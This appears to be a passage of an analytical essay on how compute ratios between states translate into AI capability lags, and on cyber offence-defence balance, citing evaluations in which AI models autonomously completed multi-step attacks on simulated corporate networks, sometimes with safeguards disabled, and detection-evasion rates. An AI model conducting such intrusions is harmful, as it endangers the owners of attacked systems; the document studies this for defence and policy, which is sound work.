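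A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, since no human would know the important secrets. This would help a government that kept its best models to itself, but it would be less help to one whose companies sold access to them. The argument also assumes that the leader's computers would be secure, which the commenter expects but doesn't demonstrate.

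The members of an alliance that grew in this way would also have to worry about each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can join up and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer that no group forms in the first place. He thinks a shared ideology, or a single government controlling the whole bloc, could overcome the problem.

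Davidson also considers how a temporary lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that had pulled far ahead might claim most of the rest before others could reach it, and would keep that advantage even after they caught up in technology. This is speculative, but it illustrates how a leader could use a fixed delay to do something that nobody could later reverse.

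### What a ratio is worth in months

A ratio of compute can be turned into a lag, the time the weaker party needs to reach a capability that the leader already has. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and the weaker party always has a fraction *r* of it, the weaker party reaches the leader's present level when *r* times *g* to the power of the lag equals 1. This gives

lag in years = ln(1/*r*) / ln(*g*).

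If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a state with 60 percent of the leader's compute would be 3.8 months behind, and one with 70 percent would be 2.7 months behind. The ten points that the Japanese navy fought over would shorten the lag by just over a month. A state with 10 percent would be about 17 months behind.

The lags are longer if compute grows more slowly. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind AI models has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute of new AI chips sold has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

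| Compute relative to the leader | Lag at 5× a year | Lag at 3.3× a year | Lag at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 months | 3.6 months | 4.7 months |
| 60% | 3.8 months | 5.1 months | 6.7 months |
| 14% (Epoch AI's shares for China) | 14.7 months | 19.8 months | 25.9 months |
| 10% (the House committee's limit) | 17.2 months | 23.1 months | 30.2 months |

This formula has no threshold either. At fivefold growth, every halving of the ratio adds 5.2 months to the lag, whether from 100 to 50 percent or from 10 to 5. The 8:1 ratio at the generous end of Phillips-Robins and Tan's range corresponds to a lag of 15.5 months, less than two months shorter than the lag at the House committee's 10:1. Estimates of smuggling and production are so uncertain that it would be hard to tell which of the two targets China had reached.

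The calculation assumes that capability depends only on compute, that both sides use compute equally well, and that their compute grows at the same rate. If Huawei falls as far behind Nvidia as Epoch AI projects and China can't import more chips, China's ratio will fall and its lag will lengthen.

A more serious problem is that a country doesn't put all its compute into a single training run. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers don't use a lot of the world's AI compute. Suppose that the United States has 100 units and its largest developer uses 15, while China has 10 and concentrates 5 in one company. The national ratio is 10 percent, but the ratio between the two developers is 33 percent, and the lag falls from 17 months to about 8. A government with little compute could therefore shorten its lag by concentrating what it has, though it would have less for everything else. The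 chips also have to work together, which limits how far a government can do this. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A compute cap changes the result because it stops the growth that lets the weaker party reach the leader's level. If holdings are frozen, *g* is 1, its logarithm is zero and the formula gives an infinite lag, so a party with 60 units never reaches 100. It can still do the same training run more slowly, as in the earlier breakout example, and better methods would help it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a party with 60 percent of the leader's compute would be 5.6 months behind. If the agreement also restricted research, and methods improved by only 10 percent a year, the same party would be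 more than five years behind. A strict treaty would therefore slow the leader but also prolong its lead.

### Testing the argument against experience

Chinese developers have been closer to the American frontier than the formula predicts. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China lagged by six months. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula predicts that lag for a country with 45 percent of the leader's compute, but China had perhaps 10 to 14 percent.

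Copying could explain the difference. Forethought gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose Chinese developers took training techniques from American companies and improved them. This supports the view that a modest share of compute can be enough, at least for staying near the frontier.

But Chinese developers may also have used more compute than the national ratio suggests, by concentrating their chips or renting others abroad. In that case, the short lag doesn't show that compute is unimportant. The Indian Express reports on research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. Export controls also work slowly, because chips last for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek trained its 2025 models partly on chips it imported before the United States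 tightened the rules in 2023. If compute matters as much as Sullivan thought, the lag should lengthen as those chips age and the new rule on renting takes effect. If the lag stays at about six months, copying is probably the better explanation.

Diminishing returns also count against the argument. Developers have found that a model's error falls smoothly as they add compute, but each further reduction takes much more compute than the last. Suppose that ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable part of the error by 11 percent. A state with 60 percent of the leader's compute would then have about 2.6 percent more avoidable error than the leader, and one with 70 percent about 1.8 percent more. Those differences seem too small to decide a contest between states. But they may understate the leader's advantage, because a long task can fail at any step, so a model with a slightly lower error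 rate can complete many more long tasks. They also leave out the leader's ability to run more copies of its model.

Sales of AI computing power surged in 2023 but have grown at a fairly steady rate since 2024, according to Epoch AI. This looks like the exponential case. Epoch AI also expects that within a few years the leading developers may use so much of the world's compute that they can add more only as fast as the industry produces it. But chip factories take years to build, so hardware could grow steadily even while research using existing chips accelerates.

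The best evidence that research is starting to accelerate comes from AI developers. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's software in May. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. Also in September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak to sustain itself.

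Feedback from AI research can widen the gap between two states even if it is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose that every 1 percent improvement in capability leads, through the AI's own research, to a further 0.5 percent, which leads to another 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. The ratio between the two sides is then squared, so a state with 60 percent of its rival's compute ends up with 0.6², or 36 percent, of its rival's capability. The ratio stops there, whereas in the squared-growth model it would keep falling. If each 1 percent leads to a further 0.8 percent, the total is 5 percent and the ratio falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. A state with less compute could therefore fall far behind well before AI research became self-sustaining, unless it could copy what the leader had found.

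## Whether defence needs less compute than attack

A smaller fleet could be enough for Japan because an American fleet lost strength in crossing the Pacific. Distance doesn't weaken computer code, so a defender with a smaller share of AI compute needs some other advantage over the attacker. Cyber defence is the best-measured case because attackers and defenders do much the same work, searching software for flaws, and researchers can count the flaws that AI models find.

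### What could take the place of the ocean

A defender can read its own source code, while an attacker may have only the finished program. The defender can also test software before release, when nobody can attack it yet. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing one of Anthropic's models. After release, the defender controls the updates, so a flaw that took an attacker months to find may be fixed the next day. The defender also has physical custody of its machines, so it can monitor them, disconnect them or restore them from a backup.

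These advantages help only a defender that uses them. Distance was different, because the American fleet would have burned oil and fouled its hulls on the way whatever the Japanese navy did. A software update doesn't hinder an attacker unless someone installs it. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, even a small investment in attack gives an advantage over a defender who invests nothing.

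Some of the defender's advantages are also smaller than they look. Much of the world's software is open source, so attackers can read it too, and an update may show them the flaw it fixes. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, describes a researcher who had an AI model turn the public details of a fix to the Chrome browser into a working attack. It took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40.

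Old systems are a worse problem, since compute doesn't help an owner who can't install a fix. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Some owners can't follow this advice because they need their systems connected.

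The attacker also needs only one flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them. This matters less if the flaws eventually run out.

### Two models of the search

Suppose that a program has a fixed number of flaws and that the defender searches it before anyone else can. If every flaw is equally hard to find and the search sometimes covers the same ground twice, the fraction still missed after an effort *D* is

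exp(−*D*/*c*),

where *c* is a constant, the effort that leaves 37 percent of the flaws undiscovered. An effort of 3*c* leaves 5 percent and 5*c* leaves 0.7 percent, whatever the attacker spends, because the attacker can't use a flaw that the defender has already removed.

Because the attacker needs only one flaw, the defender has to search for longer, but it can still succeed. If the program starts with 200 flaws, searching with 3*c* leaves ten and 5*c* leaves one or two. For a 95 percent chance of leaving none, the defender needs about 8.3*c*. With ten times as many flaws, it would need 10.6*c* for the same chance. This is an absolute requirement, like the Japanese navy's figure for submarines. If 8.3*c* comes to 50 units of compute, a state with 60 units is as safe as one with 70 or 100.

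In this model, defence takes more compute than attack until the last flaw is gone. When ten flaws are left, an attacker can expect to find one with an effort of *c*/10, a thirtieth of the defender's effort so far. Once no flaws are left, no amount of compute is enough for an attack to succeed. So a state with less compute could be safe even though defence takes more compute than attack, as long as it has enough to remove every flaw.

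In the other model, programmers keep adding new flaws, and both sides search for them at the same time. If each side's chance of finding a flaw in the next hour is proportional to its effort, the attacker finds it first with probability

*A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the attacker's effort. That is 62.5 percent against a defender with 60 percent of the attacker's compute, and 58.8 percent against one with 70 percent. There is no threshold anywhere. A defender with nine times the attacker's compute still loses one flaw in ten, and if ten new flaws appear, it has only a 35 percent chance of finding them all first.

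Most defenders are probably somewhere in between, since they can search new software for a while before attackers can. Suppose the attacker has 100 units of compute, the defender searches alone for *t* months, and *c* is the work 60 units do in one month. The attacker's chance of finding a given flaw first is then exp(−*Dt*/*c*) × *A*/(*A* + *D*), where *D* is now the defender's monthly effort.

| Months of searching alone | Attacker's chance, defender with 60 units | Attacker's chance, defender with 70 units |
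|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 58.8% |
| 1 | 23.0% | 18.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 1.8% |

Three months of exclusive access to the code protect the defender far better than ten more units of compute. Without a head start, the defender would need about 31 times the attacker's compute to reduce the attacker's chance to 3.1 percent. Time before release is probably the defender's advantage most similar to the protection an ocean gives in naval defence.

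Slow repairs help the attacker. If there is no head start and users get a fix half a month after the defender finds a flaw, the attacker's chance of finding the flaw while it is still open rises to 84 percent against a defender with 60 units and 82 percent against one with 70.

### When both sides spend more

The naval three-to-two rule assumes that the same margin is enough at any scale, whether the defender has six ships or 60. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the relative ease of attack and defence can change as both sides invest more. In their simplest cyber model, a system has *N* flaws, both sides search at random, and each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. The attacker can expect to end up with

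min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

flaws that the defender has missed. The table applies this formula to a system with 100 flaws.

| Attacker's effort | Flaws the attacker can use, defender at 60% | Flaws the attacker can use, defender at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| 50 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| 80 | 41.6 | 35.2 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| 140 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| 170 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides spend more, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later the defender benefits, having found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this OD-scaling, for offensive and then defensive. The difference between a defender at 60 percent and one at 70 percent hardly matters when spending is low. It matters a great deal at an effort of 140, and not at all once both defenders can find every flaw.

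Garfinkel and Dafoe's model resembles the first search model, in which flaws run out, except that the defender has no head start and its effort has no diminishing returns. Unlike the race model, it assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe recognise that this assumption is important, and they expect the long run to favour defence if tools let defenders find most of their flaws faster than new ones arrive. They also show that defenders benefit when both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, because the defender can fix a flaw that both sides know about.

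They don't expect every kind of defence to reach this point. If each missile faces one interceptor with a 50 percent chance of hitting it, then on average five of ten missiles get through, and 50 of 100, so doubling both sides' spending doubles the damage. A ship could escape this only by surrounding itself with a wall of interceptors, and they doubt it could do so without the interceptors hitting each other.

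### What the attack tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses simulated company networks to measure how well models carry out attacks. The attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. Its performance was still rising at that limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts in May.

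Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concluded from the April results that security had become a contest of spending. If attackers keep finding flaws for as long as they keep paying, defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. He put the price of one attempt at $12,500. Crosley puts the likely cost at a few hundred dollars, and thinks Breunig's figure is too high because it charges every token at the model's most expensive rate.

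Lower prices don't refute Breunig, since they help both sides. But his rule doesn't match either search model. If flaws run out, the attacker's spending eventually stops mattering. If they don't, and the defender spends slightly more than the attacker, the attacker still finds almost half of them first. Breunig also thinks the market value of an exploit limits what attackers will pay to find it. If so, a company might need to spend only a finite amount to defend itself against criminals. But a government preparing for war may value a way into its rival's power grid far above any market price.

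AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* shows that success rates rise by about the same number of percentage points with every doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, an attacker with 60 percent of a rival's token budget for each attempt would succeed about 4 points less often than the rival, and one with 70 percent about 2.8 points less often. The loss is small and grows gradually, with no threshold. However, an attacker with more compute could also use it to make more attempts.

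Extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit, as The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* explains. This may favour attackers, because a defender can confirm a flaw in the same way but has no similar test to show that none are left.

Weaker models do level off. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, thinks searching for flaws generally works this way, because after enough attempts a model has tried every approach it is capable of and only a better model will find more. He thinks better models and earlier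 access to them will win, rather than more chips.

If he is right, the first search model needs a floor on the share of flaws a searcher misses. A defender's AI model might miss 20 percent of the flaws however long it searches, while an attacker's better model misses only 5 percent. The attacker could then use flaws that the defender could not find. A state whose AI models are months behind its rival's would be exposed until it caught up, even if it had plenty of chips to search with.

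Better models usually take more compute to train, so the ratio still matters indirectly. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute to run for the same result. If this held for finding flaws, a state with 60 percent of its rival's compute would need twice as much running compute to do the same work. In the race model, it would search as if it had 29 percent of the rival's compute, and the rival would find 77 percent of new flaws first. If the state had 70 percent of the rival's compute, the rival would find 70 percent of new flaws first. Raising the ratio from 60 to 70 percent would therefore reduce the rival's share by 7 percentage points instead of 4.

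On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it had stronger security than The Last Ones and that nobody had deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also solved the network in every run it completed, but its median run cost $429.

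OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that it had come close to completing The Last Ones. This supports Sanfilippo, since a better model made the difference between never and always breaking in. It also suggests that securing a network once may not be enough. AISI had taken five months to design, build and secure this network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

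But the test left out some of the defender's advantages. No person or AI system responded to the intrusion, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives its success rate in evading detection as 52 percent, against 51 for the older model. A defender that monitors its machines and can disconnect them may still have an advantage that Zero Energy did not measure.

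### What defenders did with a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also used the model to search over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious, found that 1,587 were real and agreed that 1,094 were serious.

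Fixing the flaws took much longer. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 percent. Most of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

Progress was still slow after nearly five months. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but its public ledger listed only 2,736 of them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in the ledger, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Even if the higher figure is right, maintainers were fixing about 84 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to fix the roughly 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expected to confirm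 in open-source code.

The number of findings probably exaggerates the danger. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Anthropic's model had called 91.5 percent of the flaws serious, while maintainers agreed for only 51.3 percent. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that Anthropic had not released the details behind its claims and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

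Both search models assume that a flaw is gone once the defender finds it. If a defender finds 95 percent of its flaws but fixes only 14 percent of those, 87 percent of the original flaws are still open, and more compute for searching hardly helps. There were too few people to check reports and write repairs. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic planned to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

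Organisations that own their code did better. Anthropic says business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. AISI spent two weeks searching a test copy of its own research platform and fixed several real problems, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. Crosley says the project used less than £1,000 worth of tokens, though experienced engineers had to sort the important reports from the rest.

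It is harder to tell whether flaws run out. Mozilla found more than ten times as many in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in version 148 with Opus 4.6, so the weaker model had missed most of them. But Garrity recounts that Mythos Preview reported only five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and only one was a vulnerability. Curl may be close to the point where more searching with that model is useless. In 18 other cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. So different searchers sometimes find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think helps defenders.

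### Where defence may cost more

Biological defence may be less favourable to a state with little compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours the attacker and that AI may increase this advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives one reason, which is that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one.

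A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a new medicine needs trials, factories and people to administer it. As with new weapons, compute mainly speeds up the design. Even a state with more compute than its attacker might therefore not have enough to protect itself from a biological attack. Stocks of protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks could protect it better, and they depend much less on AI chips.

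### A test that would decide between the models

AISI's published tests vary the attacker's budget and leave the network unchanged. To find out which search model holds, researchers would also have to vary the defender's budget. They could let one AI system search and repair a network with a budget *D*, let another attack it with a budget *A*, then repeat the experiment with both budgets doubled. In the race model, *A*/(*A* + *D*) stays the same, so the attacker should succeed as often as before. If flaws run out, the attacker should eventually succeed less often as the budgets grow. Success might rise before it falls, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, so researchers would need to double the budgets more than once.

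The researchers would have to choose a measure of success beforehand. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the balance can refer to how much damage attacks do, how difficult they are or whether they make conflict more likely. It also questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to help the defender either way. This is reasonable advice for a software company, but a government deciding whether to accept 60 percent of a rival's compute needs to know which side the balance favours.

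The overlap between independent searches of real software would also help to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose that two searches of the same program find 80 and 60 flaws, with 40 in common. The second search found half of the first search's 80 flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 120. Together the searches found 100, so about 20 remain. If they had only eight flaws in common, the estimated total would be 600, with 468 still to find. The searches would have to use different kinds of models, because similar models tend to miss the same flaws, which would make the program look safer than it is.

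Researchers would then need to repeat this with each new version of the program, and count how many flaws its developers had added and how many they had fixed. However thoroughly anyone searches, the defender can eventually catch up only if developers fix flaws faster than they add them. Researchers should count only fixes that users have installed, and they should include old systems, not just well-maintained programs like curl, since an attacker will choose whichever is easier to attack.
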